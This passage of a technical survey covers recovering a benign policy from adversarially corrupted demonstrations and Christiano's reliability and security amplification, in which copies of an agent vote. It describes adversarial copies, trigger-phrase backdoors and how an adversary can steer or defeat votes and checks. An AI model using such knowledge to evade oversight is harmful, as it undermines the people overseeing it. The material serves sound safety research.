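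2. If the benign policy is in charge, the probability of the states and actions so far is the product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the factors π(a | s) for the actions taken. If the adversary is in charge, σ(a | s) replaces π(a | s) and everything else is the same.
3. Bayes' rule compares the two products, and the shared factors cancel:

w = (1 − ε) · Π π(a | s) / [(1 − ε) · Π π(a | s) + ε · Π σ(a | s)],

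where Π denotes the product over the actions so far.

4. The probability that the next action is a, in the current state s, is then w · π(a | s) + (1 − w) · σ(a | s).

The last line has the same form as the mixture formula, but the corruption rate is now 1 − w and changes with every action. Each action multiplies the odds in favour of the benign policy by π(a | s) / σ(a | s).

For example, let the benign cart go forward nine times in ten in the hall and otherwise wait. The adversarial policy goes forward three times in ten and otherwise waits, and ε is 0.1. While the cart waits it stays in the hall, so the same state can come up with different histories:

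| History in the hall | Probability that the benign policy is in charge | Probability of going forward next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| One wait | 0.563 | 0.638 |
| Two waits | 0.155 | 0.393 |

A memoryless policy has only one probability of going forward in a given state. The observer sees three, so they can conclude that someone interfered, which they could never do from a single decision.

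Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, describe the same kind of mixture as a way for an agent to explore its environment. The agent picks one of several policies at the start and keeps to it. They point out that the result need not be an ordinary memoryless policy, because its actions are no longer independent of one another once the states are known. But they also use an older lemma that shows how easily an observer could miss this. In endless episodes with later steps discounted, if a memoryless policy chooses each action in the same share of visits to each state as the mixture does, it also visits every state exactly as often.

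An observer who only counts actions by state would therefore see what looks like a Markov adversary with a state-dependent rate. If the benign policy visits s on average d(s) times per episode and the adversarial policy e(s) times, the apparent rate is

η(s) = ε · e(s) / [(1 − ε) · d(s) + ε · e(s)].

In the example, the apparent rate in the hall over three steps is 0.18, almost twice ε, because the adversarial policy stays there longer. The effect can be much larger in longer episodes. Suppose the benign cart always goes forward, the adversarial one always waits, and the horizon is 50. Nine episodes in ten are benign, but a benign episode has one step in the hall and an adversarial one has fifty, so about 85 per cent of all actions in the hall are waits.

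*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that the expert supplied more than half of the state-action samples. That assumption holds here, because 90 per cent of the samples are benign. But a learner that picked the most common action in each state would still leave the cart in the hall.

### What the history gives back

The history can also undo this damage. In the three-step example, the cart waits at its first step with probability 0.16, at its first two steps with probability 0.058, and at all three with probability 0.0352. Let p and q be the two policies' waiting rates, b their sum and c their product. Both rates satisfy x² = bx − c, so

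0.058 = 0.16b − c and 0.0352 = 0.058b − 0.16c.

The solution is b = 0.8 and c = 0.07, so the rates are 0.1 and 0.7, and the share of episodes with the higher rate is 0.1. The observer has recovered both policies in the hall from their mixed behaviour, but can tell which one is benign only by assuming that ε is below one half.

This calculation depends on the adversarial policy having no memory. An adversary with memory could wait at one rate on the first step and another on the second. If the benign policy is deterministic and ε is below one half, though, a simpler method works against any adversarial policy:

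1. In each starting state, find the most common first action. It is the benign one, because at least a share 1 − ε of the episodes take it.
2. Keep only the episodes that took it. The benign policy takes its own action with certainty and the adversary at most with certainty, so discarding the others can't lower the benign share.
3. Repeat at the next step, and so on to the end of the episode.

For the cart with a horizon of 50, the first step already gives "forward", and the waits that dominate the overall count drop out.

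If the benign policy is stochastic and the adversary has memory, the ceiling for single actions carries over to whole episodes. A policy fits if, for every possible episode, its probability is at most the observed probability divided by 1 − α, where α is now the cap on ε. This can be a very tight limit. Suppose that an agent faces the same decision 50 times per episode, that its observed behaviour doesn't depend on history, and that α is 0.1. An episode that consists of one action repeated 50 times gives

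π(a) ≤ μ(a) · 0.9^(−1/50) ≈ 1.0021 · μ(a).

The benign probability of any action is at most 0.2 per cent higher than the observed probability, whereas with a single decision it could have been 11 per cent higher.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) considers the limiting case of this, with infinitely many trajectories of infinite length. Its theorem concerns experts whose behaviour depends on a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout each trajectory. In an environment where the expert keeps returning to the same states, the learner can estimate each trajectory's policy by counting the actions within it. Under whole-episode corruption, the observer could then sort the episodes by policy and, with ε below one half, take the policy that most of them share. This method depends on the expert revisiting states. The original cart passes through the hall only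 once, so a single episode gives almost no information about how often it would wait there.

Sorting does not help in states that the benign policy never visits. If the cart can reach a storeroom behind the hall by going back, but the benign policy never takes it there, every recorded visit comes from an adversarial episode. The benign policy has zero probability of being in charge in the storeroom, so the observations are consistent with anything it might do there. Corruption at individual steps is more informative because a single replaced action can push the cart into the storeroom. The benign policy then chooses most of the actions that follow, so the observer sees how it recovers. Sriraman and colleagues mention DART, a 2017 imitation method that injects noise into a teacher's actions for this reason.

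Keeping the majority also relies on episodes being corrupted at random. An adversary that could choose which episodes to corrupt might take over every one that begins on the ramp, if those are rare enough, and the observer would learn nothing about the benign policy there. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary with that choice, though it alters rewards and next states, not actions. It sees each step before deciding whether to interfere, and its only limit is the share ε of episodes it may corrupt. The paper shows that for any learning algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm fails to find a policy within ε / (2(1 − γ)) of the best, where γ is the discount factor. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, that is a loss of 0.5 on a scale that runs to 100. Even infinite data can't remove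 this loss, because the adversary can make two different environments look alike.

Some noise lies between the two extremes and persists for a few steps. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* that this misleads a learner because a disturbance moves the agent into a new state and is still present when the agent acts there. The learner then treats part of the noise as a response to the state. They use instrumental variable regression to remove this false association. This econometric technique uses a quantity that affects the state but is unrelated to the current noise. Their two algorithms recover the policy without live queries and compare favourably with plain copying in simulated control tasks. Sriraman and colleagues call the assumptions behind this work very strong.

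### How many episodes are clean

The chance of an entirely clean episode, 1 − ε under whole-episode corruption and (1 − η)^H under step-by-step corruption, differs more and more as episodes get longer:

| Steps in the episode | Whole-episode, ε = 0.05 | Step by step, η = 0.05 | Step by step, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 95% | about 5 × 10^(−21)% | 0.004% |

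Under step-by-step corruption, 95 per cent of 100-step episodes are clean only if the adversary replaces no more than about one action in 1,950. Proposals to have several copies of an agent vote usually assume the percentages in the first column.

The benign policy can still be identifiable when clean episodes are scarce, because the observer can learn what the agent does in each state from episodes that contain replacements elsewhere. The scarcity matters most in tasks where one wrong action makes the rest of the path unreachable. In such a task, with η at 0.05, an observer would need to record about 170 episodes, on average, to see one that follows the benign path through 100 steps.

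### What each adversary leaves identifiable

The table assumes unlimited data and a benign policy without memory. For the random and Markov adversaries, it covers only states the observer sees.

| Adversary | Conditions | What the observer can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The benign policy avoids each action in at least one state | The rate, the noise and the benign policy |
| Random | The benign policy takes some action in every state | An upper limit on the noise for each action, and a range of benign policies |
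| Markov, cap on the rate in each state | Deterministic benign policy, cap below one half | The benign policy |
| Markov, cap on the rate in each state | Stochastic benign policy | A separate range for each state |
| Markov, limit on the average rate only | Deterministic benign policy | In the 100-state example, the benign action in at least 95 states, but not which 95 |
| Whole-episode, chance picks the episodes | Deterministic benign policy, ε below one half | The benign action in every state the benign policy reaches |
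| Whole-episode, chance picks the episodes | Stochastic benign policy, endless episodes that keep returning to the same states, ε below one half | The benign policy in the states it keeps returning to |

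## Theorems on recovery: assumptions that single out the benign policy

A deterministic benign policy always takes the same action in a given state, which makes it much easier to recover than a stochastic one. Suppose a Markov adversary can replace up to a share α of the actions in each state with any others it chooses. The benign action then has an observed probability of at least 1 − α. Any other action appears only when the adversary inserts it, so its observed probability is at most α. If α is below one half, the benign action is therefore the most common one in every state, and the observer can identify it without knowing α or how the adversary chooses replacements.

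The condition also holds against an adversary that sees the benign action before deciding whether to intervene. Seeing the action helped the adversary a lot against a stochastic cart, because it could single out the waits. It gives no advantage when the benign action in a state is always the same, because the adversary can't single out one action from others there.

A higher cap may still leave only one deterministic candidate. A deterministic policy fits only if its action has an observed probability of at least 1 − α. The cart goes forward with probability 0.7, waits with probability 0.2 and goes back with probability 0.1, so "always forward" remains the only deterministic candidate at any cap below 0.8.

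### Noise that is spread thinly

Sriraman and colleagues get past one half by limiting how concentrated the noise can be. They call ν ρ-smooth if it gives no action a probability above ρ, in any state or at any step. An action other than the benign one then has an observed probability of at most αρ, while the benign action still has at least 1 − α. The benign action is certain to be the most common if 1 − α > αρ, or equivalently

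α(1 + ρ) < 1.

| ρ | The cap α must be below | Observed probability of the benign action at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |

At ρ = 1 the noise is unrestricted, and the majority condition applies again. At ρ = 0.01 the adversary can replace almost 99 actions in 100, and the benign action is still the most frequent because the replacements are spread over at least a hundred actions.

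At the boundary, wrong actions can tie with the benign one. For example, if ρ = 0.1, α = 1/1.1, and the noise is spread evenly over ten wrong actions, all eleven actions have an observed probability of 1/11. Any of them could be the benign action, with the noise spread over the other ten, so more data wouldn't help. At ρ = 1 the tie is between two actions, as with the cart that goes forward half the time and back half the time. Beyond the boundary, a wrong action can be more likely than the benign one.

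The condition is stricter than necessary when there are very few actions. If the cart has three actions and ρ is 1/3, the noise must be uniform, so it adds the same probability to every action. The benign action then remains the most probable at any rate below 1, but the formula allows rates only up to 0.75.

Smoothness is plausible for random typing errors, since a slip of the finger could produce many different characters. But someone who misspells "receive" will nearly always write "recieve", so ρ is close to 1 at that point in the text. A Markov adversary can produce the same effect on purpose by always inserting the same wrong action. The data can show that an assumption is false. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, only the most common action should have an observed probability above 0.05. A runner-up at 0.2 therefore means that the cap is too low, the noise is less smooth than assumed, or the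 benign policy is stochastic. If no such runner-up appears, the assumptions may still be false, because a stochastic benign policy can produce the same pattern.

### How NAILGUN works

NAILGUN is the algorithm that Sriraman and colleagues propose for unknown corruption. It relies on live queries. Its inputs are α, ρ and a finite class Π of deterministic policies that includes the benign one. The learner starts by giving every policy in Π the same weight and computing a multiplier,

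r = √((1 − α) / (αρ)),

which is above 1 exactly when α(1 + ρ) < 1. Each round has four steps.

1. In each state, the learner adds up the weights of the policies that would take each action. Its greedy policy takes the action with the largest total.
2. The learner runs the greedy policy for one episode.
3. It asks the corrupted policy for an action in every state it visited.
4. For each reply, it multiplies by r the weight of every policy that would have taken the same action. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

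After n rounds, the learner picks one round at random and returns the greedy policy from that round.

Suppose that Π contains "always forward", which is the benign policy, and a wrong policy that waits on the ramp. With α = 0.3 and ρ = 1, r is 1.528. When the corrupted policy replies "forward" on the ramp, the wrong policy's weight relative to the benign one's shrinks by a factor of 0.655. When the reply is "wait", it grows by a factor of 1.528. In the worst case 70 per cent of replies are "forward" and 30 per cent are "wait", and the expected factor is 0.7 × 0.655 + 0.3 × 1.528 = 0.917. So the wrong policy loses ground on average. In general, the expected factor for each visited state where a policy differs from the benign one is at most 1 − g, where

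g = (√(1 − α) − √(αρ))².

The formula for r is the one that makes g as large as possible.

The proof then bounds the number of episodes that contain a mistake. If the greedy policy takes a wrong action somewhere in an episode, at least half the total weight must belong to policies that are wrong in that state, and the replies lower the weight of those policies on average. Let W be 1 divided by the benign policy's weight. W starts at |Π|, the number of policies in the class, and never falls below 1. In each round, W is expected to shrink by a fraction of at least g/2 times the probability that the episode contains a mistake. The expected number of episodes with a mistake is therefore at most 2 · log|Π| / g, however many rounds the learner plays and however long the episodes are. For a class of 1,000 policies, this bound is about 165 episodes at α = 0.3 and ρ = 1, and about 59 at α = 0.5 and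 ρ = 0.1.

NAIL, the algorithm that Sriraman and colleagues propose for known corruption, also uses live queries. It scores each candidate policy by the probability that it would produce the observed replies after corruption, which requires knowing η and ν. NAILGUN only counts each candidate's agreements with the replies. This score is crude and can grow with the length of the episode, but a greedy learner works as long as the benign action has the most weight, even if the weights aren't accurate probabilities. Suppose that 1 per cent of the weight is on policies that are wrong at each of 100 steps. A learner that sampled each action separately according to the weights would make at least one mistake in about 63 per cent of episodes, whereas a greedy learner would make none.

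When Π contains every deterministic policy, the update rule makes each policy's weight a product of separate factors, one for each state. The greedy action in a state is therefore the most common reply there so far, whatever the values of α and ρ. A smaller class has the advantage that replies in one state also give information about the benign action in others.

### The guarantee and its limits

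Theorem 9 of Sriraman and colleagues states that, if Π contains the benign policy and α(1 + ρ) < 1, the policy that NAILGUN returns after n episodes satisfies

E[D] ≤ C · log|Π| / ((1 − α(1 + ρ))² · n).

Here D is the Hellinger distance between the learned policy's episodes and the benign policy's, and C is a constant. The bound doesn't include the horizon H, although each episode requires H queries. Since the benign policy is deterministic, the loss in return is at most a constant times R · D, without the √D term of the general case. The appendix gives the bound explicitly as 4 · log|Π| / (g · n). To reduce D to 0.01 with 1,000 policies, the learner needs about 33,000 episodes at α = 0.3 and ρ = 1, and about 12,000 at α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1.

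The margin, 1 − α(1 + ρ), is the smallest possible gap between the observed probabilities of the benign action and any other. If the noise is unrestricted and the cap rises from 0.3 to 0.45, the margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 and the bound on the number of episodes grows 16-fold. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) restates the theorem for language models and attributes the squared margin to the difficulty of telling clean replies from corrupted ones. In on-policy distillation (OPD), a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own output. The paper adds that a student trained only to match a corrupted teacher is not guaranteed to recover the benign policy.

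Proposition 3 gives a lower bound that applies to any algorithm. The proof uses a two-step task in which all policies take the same first action. With a small probability this leads to a state where they differ, and otherwise to one where they agree. In the state where they differ, each policy has its own action. The noise never chooses the benign policy's action, gives probability ρ to the action of every other policy, and gives whatever is left to a spare action. To keep the expected loss below Δ, a learner needs at least on the order of

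αρ / (Δ · (1 − α(1 + ρ))²)

episodes. This matches the dependence on accuracy and margin in Theorem 9, and Sriraman and colleagues call NAILGUN optimal up to constant factors if α and ρ count as constants. For very smooth noise the two bounds are far apart, because αρ is then tiny. A sharper lower bound in the appendix narrows the gap. At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, it is about 20 times as large as the simpler one.

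The theorem assumes a constant corruption rate, but its proof uses only the limits on the probability of each reply, so it also covers a Markov adversary that varies its rate between 0 and α. It doesn't cover an adversary with a limit only on its average rate, which could corrupt every reply in some states. Whole-episode corruption also breaks the proof, because the replies in an episode can then all be wrong together. Suppose ε is 0.3, r is 1.528, and a wrong policy agrees with the adversary at ten steps where the benign policy does something else. In three episodes out of ten, the wrong policy's weight relative to the benign policy's grows by a factor of r¹⁰, or about 69, so the average factor per episode is about 20. NAILGUN might still succeed, since most episodes shift weight toward the benign policy, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

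### A restricted class of policies

A stochastic benign policy can also be identified if the observer has good reason to think it belongs to a limited class whose members are far enough apart in total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two policies give to each action. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that if an adversary can contaminate a share α of the data arbitrarily, nobody can tell apart two distributions whose distance is at most α/(1 − α).

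To prove the converse, suppose π₁ and π₂ both fit the observations. The observed probability of each action a is then at least 1 − α times the larger of π₁(a) and π₂(a). Those larger values add up to 1 plus the distance between the policies, and the observed probabilities add up to 1, so the distance is at most α/(1 − α). The benign policy is therefore identifiable if every two members of the class are farther apart than that in at least one state the observer sees. Two deterministic policies are at distance 1 wherever they differ, and α/(1 − α) is below 1 only when α < 0.5, which is the majority condition again.

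For example, suppose the manufacturer sells a bold cart that waits on the ramp 10 per cent of the time and a cautious one that waits 60 per cent of the time, and both go forward otherwise. The distance between them is 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 0.429 for a cap of 0.3, so an observer can tell which of the two a cart is, whatever the noise. A third model that waits 40 per cent of the time would be too close to both to be reliably told apart from them.

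An adversary that chooses when to intervene can do more damage. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) uses the fact that contaminating a share α of a distribution moves it by a distance of at most α. Such an adversary can reach every distribution within that distance, so it can make any two policies up to 2α apart look the same. With a cap of 0.3, it can hide a distance of up to 0.6, which is enough to make the bold cart look the same as the cautious one. Whole-episode corruption is easier to handle because the relevant distance is between distributions over entire episodes. If the cart faces ten such decisions in an episode, the episode distributions for the models that wait 10 and 40 per cent of the time are 0.76 apart, well above the limit of 0.429.

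If no policy in the class fits the data, the choice of class was wrong. A fit doesn't confirm the choice, because a policy outside the class can look exactly like one inside it once both are corrupted.

### An action the benign policy never takes

Irreducibility, which Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced in 2010, also allows for stochastic benign policies. Zhu and colleagues write κ(P | ν) for the largest share of ν that a distribution P could contain, which is the smallest ratio P(a)/ν(a), as before. The benign policy is irreducible if κ(π | ν) is 0. The mixture formula gives

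κ(μ | ν) = η + (1 − η) · κ(π | ν).

If the benign policy isn't irreducible, the observer overestimates the rate by exactly the last term. A small violation causes only a small error. For example, when the benign cart goes back 1 per cent of the time and the noise is uniform, κ(π | ν) is at most 0.03, so the estimate of η is at most 0.03 too high. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) likewise finds that the overestimate varies smoothly with the amount of hidden noise, and treats the maximum as a convention that makes the answer unique.

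Irreducibility allows any corruption rate below 1, but it rules out any benign policy that takes every action the noise takes. The observer can't test this assumption from the data, and must either know ν beforehand or learn it by pooling states under a random adversary. The method fails against a Markov adversary whose noise is unknown and varies between states.

Sometimes the designers can name an action that the benign policy never takes, such as driving the cart off the edge of the dock. Every occurrence of that action comes from the adversary, so its observed probability is a lower bound on η. If the noise is also ρ-smooth, η is at least that probability divided by ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a forbidden action observed 2 per cent of the time means that the adversary replaces at least 20 per cent of actions. This bound could show that an assumed cap on η is too low, but an adversary that knows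 about the forbidden action can avoid it.

### Several corrupted teachers

If several teachers have the same benign policy but different corruption, each teacher's behaviour puts an upper limit on how often the benign policy can take each action, and the lowest limit applies. With corruption capped at 0.3, the cart seen so far might be meant to wait up to 28.6 per cent of the time. If a second cart of the same design never waits, the designers can't have wanted either cart to wait.

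Teachers with the same noise at different rates are more informative. Suppose one cart's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and another's are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Every mixture of π and ν lies on the line between them, so these two points determine the line. If π and ν each avoid some action that the other takes, they are the points where the line leaves the set of valid probability distributions, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.667, 0.333). But the observer can't yet tell which of the two is benign. The corruption rates are 0.3 and 0.6 if (1, 0, 0) is benign, and 0.7 and 0.4 otherwise.

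Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) study a similar setting in *Imitating the Imperfect*. Each demonstrator's data mixes samples from one optimal and one suboptimal policy, in proportions unknown to the learner. Their method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator supplied each state-action pair, and uses its output to estimate the probability that the pair is optimal. It then re-estimates each demonstrator's skill and repeats. They use a few expert queries to identify which component is optimal, and note that one query is enough. Good data need not be in the majority, but the demonstrators must differ in skill. The result that the estimated probabilities are correct also assumes correct skill levels, which the algorithm has to estimate from those same probabilities.

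For discrete actions, *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) instead assumes that every demonstrator's errors are uniformly random. This determines which end of the line is benign, unless the benign policy is itself uniform. The paper also allows a demonstrator's skill to vary from state to state.

Some theorems on noisy labels establish how many annotators are needed. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) reports an earlier result that requires at least three "informative" labels per example. It criticises that notion of informativeness as hard to relate to real annotators. Its own result avoids the notion, but requires more labels and assumes they are independent and identically distributed. These theorems apply to policies only if the teachers report on the same benign action, like three faulty cameras filming one cart. If each teacher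 independently draws its own action from a stochastic benign policy, comparing their replies to the same question gives no information beyond each teacher's action frequencies.

If there are at least three teachers and at least three actions, the observer can test the shared-noise assumption, which requires the teachers' observed action probabilities to lie on one line in every state. The test does not detect an adversary that corrupts all the teachers in the same way and at the same rate, in which case they give the observer no more information than one teacher would.

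### A few trusted demonstrations

When corrupted data fits several policies, a few demonstrations known to come from the benign policy can determine which one is right. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) calls this semi-verified learning. It also studies list-decodable learning, in which the learner may return several answers. Both are meant for data of which half or more is bad, where quite different explanations can fit equally well. In the example of the cart that goes forward half the time and back half the time, a deterministic benign policy must either always go forward or always go back on the ramp, and one trusted action there shows which.

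*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that a learner can produce a short list of candidate answers from the untrusted data and use the trusted data only to choose among them. This can take far fewer trusted points than the problem has dimensions. But if the list is inaccurate, the final answer will be too.

The states that trusted demonstrations cover matter as much as the number of demonstrations. In the 100-state example, an adversary with a cap of one half created an even split in ten states, so 1,024 policies fit. An observer who can choose which states to check needs ten trusted actions, but if the actions come from random states, covering all ten takes about 293 on average. A stochastic benign policy also requires more trusted data, because the observer has to estimate probabilities. If a cart should wait about 20 per cent of the time in some state, estimating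 that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 trusted observations of that state.

Some methods need trusted information about only part of the data. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) assumes that some demonstrations come with confidence scores. One of its two methods trains a classifier to predict scores for the rest, then imitates the demonstrations. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a learner can recover simple threshold rules even when most crowd workers are adversarial, as long as the other workers' error rates stay within a suitable bound.

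Trusted data places no restriction on the benign policy, but the reason to trust the data has to come from outside it. The observer can detect a few failures, such as when a trusted action never occurs in ample corrupted data from the same state, which contradicts the mixture formula. This check does not detect an adversary that interferes only in states the trusted demonstrations miss, or one that tampers with the trusted source.

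### Stochastic benign policies

Theorem 9 does not cover stochastic benign policies under unknown corruption. No theorem could cover all of them, because a deterministic policy and a stochastic one can behave identically when the same noise corrupts them at different rates. Sriraman and colleagues defend the restriction by citing mathematics and coding, where they think of the expert as producing one fixed correct output. However, a proof or program can usually be written in many acceptable ways, and an expert that varies its wording is stochastic.

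In a footnote, they conjecture that the same results could hold under a more general margin condition instead of determinism and smoothness. They leave this to future work, along with how far the assumptions can be relaxed if one only wants the right answer in the limit of unlimited data.

One candidate is to require a clear favourite in each state. If the benign policy takes its favourite action with probability at least p, that action remains the most common after corruption whenever

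(1 − α)(2p − 1) > αρ.

By the mixture formula, when p = 0.9 the cap must be below 0.444 with unrestricted noise, or below 0.889 with ρ = 0.1. But this recovers only the favourite action. If the benign policy takes that action with probability 0.9 at each of 50 steps, a learner that always takes it produces episodes at a Hellinger distance of 0.93 from the benign policy's. The learner might earn a good return, but recovering the favourite action does not ensure the small distance that Theorem 9 guarantees.

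To provide that guarantee, a condition would have to separate whole policies, as the distance α/(1 − α) does for a restricted class. The deterministic policy and the stochastic alternative are never more than α apart, so no class that satisfies this condition can contain both. The condition makes the benign policy identifiable, but it doesn't provide an algorithm that finds the policy without knowing η and ν, let alone one whose complexity is independent of the horizon.

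## An informal argument: comparing independent copies

A designer who can run a corrupted agent, not just watch it, may be able to get benign behaviour without working out the benign policy. The designer runs several copies and has them check one another's decisions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in 2016 and called the problem reliability amplification. The aim is to combine copies that usually behave well into a system that misbehaves much less often than any one of them.

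Christiano needed this as part of a larger plan. In what he calls capability amplification, many copies of a weak agent divide up a hard task, so the group can do more than any single copy. The group also has more ways to fail. Suppose that a task takes ten copies, that each has a 1 per cent chance of being adversarial, and that one bad copy ruins the result. The group then fails 9.6 per cent of the time. Ten such groups working together contain 100 copies and fail 63 per cent of the time. (These figures, like the other calculations here, follow from the set-up.)

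### The distribution the copies come from

Christiano starts with a probability distribution over policies, from which each copy draws its own. The distribution is ε-close to benign if it is within total variation distance ε of some distribution over benign policies. The probabilities that these two distributions give to any set of policies differ by at most ε, so each draw is benign with probability at least 1 − ε. Each copy can therefore be treated as following a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one otherwise. This is whole-episode corruption with a separate draw for each copy.

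A policy is benign here only if it behaves well on every input. An agent that behaves perfectly until it reads one particular phrase is adversarial by this definition, and if every copy has that flaw, ε is 1.

### Three agents and a vote

For a single decision, the scheme works like this:

1. The designer draws three copies.
2. They discuss the decision for a while, and each proposes an action.
3. Each copy approves as many of the three proposals as it likes.
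4. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three copies are benign, the chosen action should be too. Two or more are adversarial with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent, and Christiano counts those cases as failures. Exactly one is adversarial with probability about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then select the adversary's one time in three, leaving the overall failure rate at ε. The vote therefore helps only if benign copies are better than chance at recognising each other or good actions.

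If they never make a mistake, each good proposal gets at least two approvals and the bad one gets only its author's. The failure rate then falls from ε to order ε², which Christiano regards as the best case. Suppose instead that a lone adversary's proposal wins with probability q. The failure rate is then at most

3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε at 1 per cent and q at 0.1, this is 0.32 per cent. A second round, with groups of three instead of single copies, would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent if groups judge as well as individuals. Christiano thinks this kind of improvement, by a roughly constant factor per round, is more likely than the squared one.

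A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) makes the hope about better-than-chance judgement more precise. Several verifiers check each candidate answer. The system accepts the answer only if they all do, and otherwise generates a new one. If each verifier is Λ times as likely to accept a correct answer as an incorrect one, and their errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, each acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by Λ. Six verifiers with Λ = 1.5 are enough to cut a failure rate of 1 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. But the theorem assumes that the verifiers are honest, and an adversarial one could approve every bad answer or block every good one.

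### Why the abilities must be balanced

A lone adversary can do harm even when its own proposal loses. If it approves one of the two good proposals, that proposal gets three approvals and the other gets two, so the adversary decides which one the group adopts. It has this influence whenever at least one of the three copies is adversarial, which is about three times as likely as a single copy being adversarial.

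The benign copies can compensate for an adversary that is no smarter than they are by favouring the better proposal. A much smarter adversary could choose the proposal with a flaw that neither benign copy can foresee. Christiano therefore requires the copies to have roughly equal abilities, and thinks that any scheme of this type probably needs the same. His extreme case is a distribution that usually yields a friendly human and occasionally a malicious superintelligence. Two humans deliberating with a superintelligence would probably lose control of the outcome, despite being the majority. Roughly equal ability is a separate assumption because total variation distance limits only how often a copy is adversarial, not how capable it is.

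### What a majority vote can and can't repair

A plain majority vote is easier to analyse. Suppose each input has one right answer and three copies fail on it independently, each with probability p. The vote fails if at least two copies fail, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. The table compares three agents, each of which fails on 10 per cent of inputs on average.

| How a single copy fails | One copy | Vote of three | Vote of eleven |
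|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time on every input | 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Always, on one input in ten | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% of the time, on one input in seven | 10% | 11.2% | 13.2% |

On the bad inputs in the last row, a majority vote of three copies raises the failure rate from 70 to 78.4 per cent. Voting helps on inputs where each copy fails less than half the time, and does harm on inputs where each copy fails more than half the time but not always. A test that measured only average reliability couldn't tell these agents apart. *Odds Law* notes that if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters eventually makes the majority always wrong.

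Repeated checking has a similar limit. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) considers a verifier that judges the same candidate several times independently and takes the majority verdict. The paper proves that this improves reliability but doesn't move any candidate across the gap between acceptance and rejection. If the verifier usually accepts a bad answer, the majority verdict will therefore accept it even more often.

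Readers raised both difficulties in comments on Christiano's proposal. One pointed out that the mechanism relies on independent results, since combining three identical agents doesn't help. Another observed that the chance of failure must be small on every input, and that the mechanism makes things worse on questions where the agent is very likely to fail. Christiano replied that a benign policy has to be benign on all inputs, and he described security amplification as the problem of agents that are benign on only most inputs. His definition therefore excludes the last two rows of the table unless ε is large, but it doesn't provide a way to check that a real agent belongs in the first row.

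The second reader also asked where failures that don't depend on the input would come from. If the agent receives only simple inputs that keep it well behaved, a vote should have nothing left to fix. One possible source is training, since a run might have a small chance of producing an agent with the wrong goals, whatever input it later receives. Copies from separate runs could then fail independently, while copies of a single trained model would all be benign or all be adversarial.

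Even partial dependence limits how much extra copies can help. Suppose that all the copies share one draw a fifth of the time and otherwise draw separately. With ε at 1 per cent, the failure rate can't fall below 0.2 per cent, however many copies the designer adds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents built on language models often share training data and fail together, whereas the classical results on combining predictors assume independent errors. It also describes how agents that read one another's output can all adopt the same false claim as a premise. The discussion before Christiano's vote could spread errors in this way.

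### Security amplification

An adversary with a limited budget may concentrate its interference in a few states, and a vote can't help if every copy fails there. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses copies of himself to distinguish independent failures from shared ones. He imagines that on one day in a million he feels an urge to destroy the world. A large group of copies is very unlikely to contain more than one with that urge. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, ten copies shown the argument would all do so.

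Security amplification is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than its members. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that causes bad behaviour, because an attacker will search for one. His proposed method, meta-execution, splits an input into pieces so that no copy of the agent has to read the whole. Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. One copy could receive a sentence containing that phrase as a list of words, while other copies represent the words and answer questions about them. The group might then understand the sentence even though no member has read the phrase.

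The copies would also vary their messages at random, so that an attacker couldn't force one copy to write the phrase to another. The phrase might still turn up by accident in a long computation, but reliability amplification is meant to fix occasional failures like this, so the two methods could complement each other.

The argument requires the smallest pieces to be safe. Christiano calls an input complex if a person choosing inputs at random would rarely produce it, and he hopes that even the simplest attack is more complex than the pieces. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random inputs contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. By his estimate, ten people could generate about 2 million inputs a year, so they would need about 50 years to reach 100 million by random testing. He expects that some deliberate selection would find attacks ten to a thousand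 times as often as random testing would.

Dividing the input also makes a group less capable, since it translates a sentence less well if no member may read all of it. In a note added to the original proposal, Christiano conceded that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. He also left open whether a group of cooperative agents will itself be cooperative. Patterns of behaviour that spread well within the group might lead it to pursue aims that none of its members had.

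### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

Majority voting needs benign copies to give the same answer, but many tasks have several good answers. In Christiano's example, an agent picks with equal probability among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't agree on anything, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others, and no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent.

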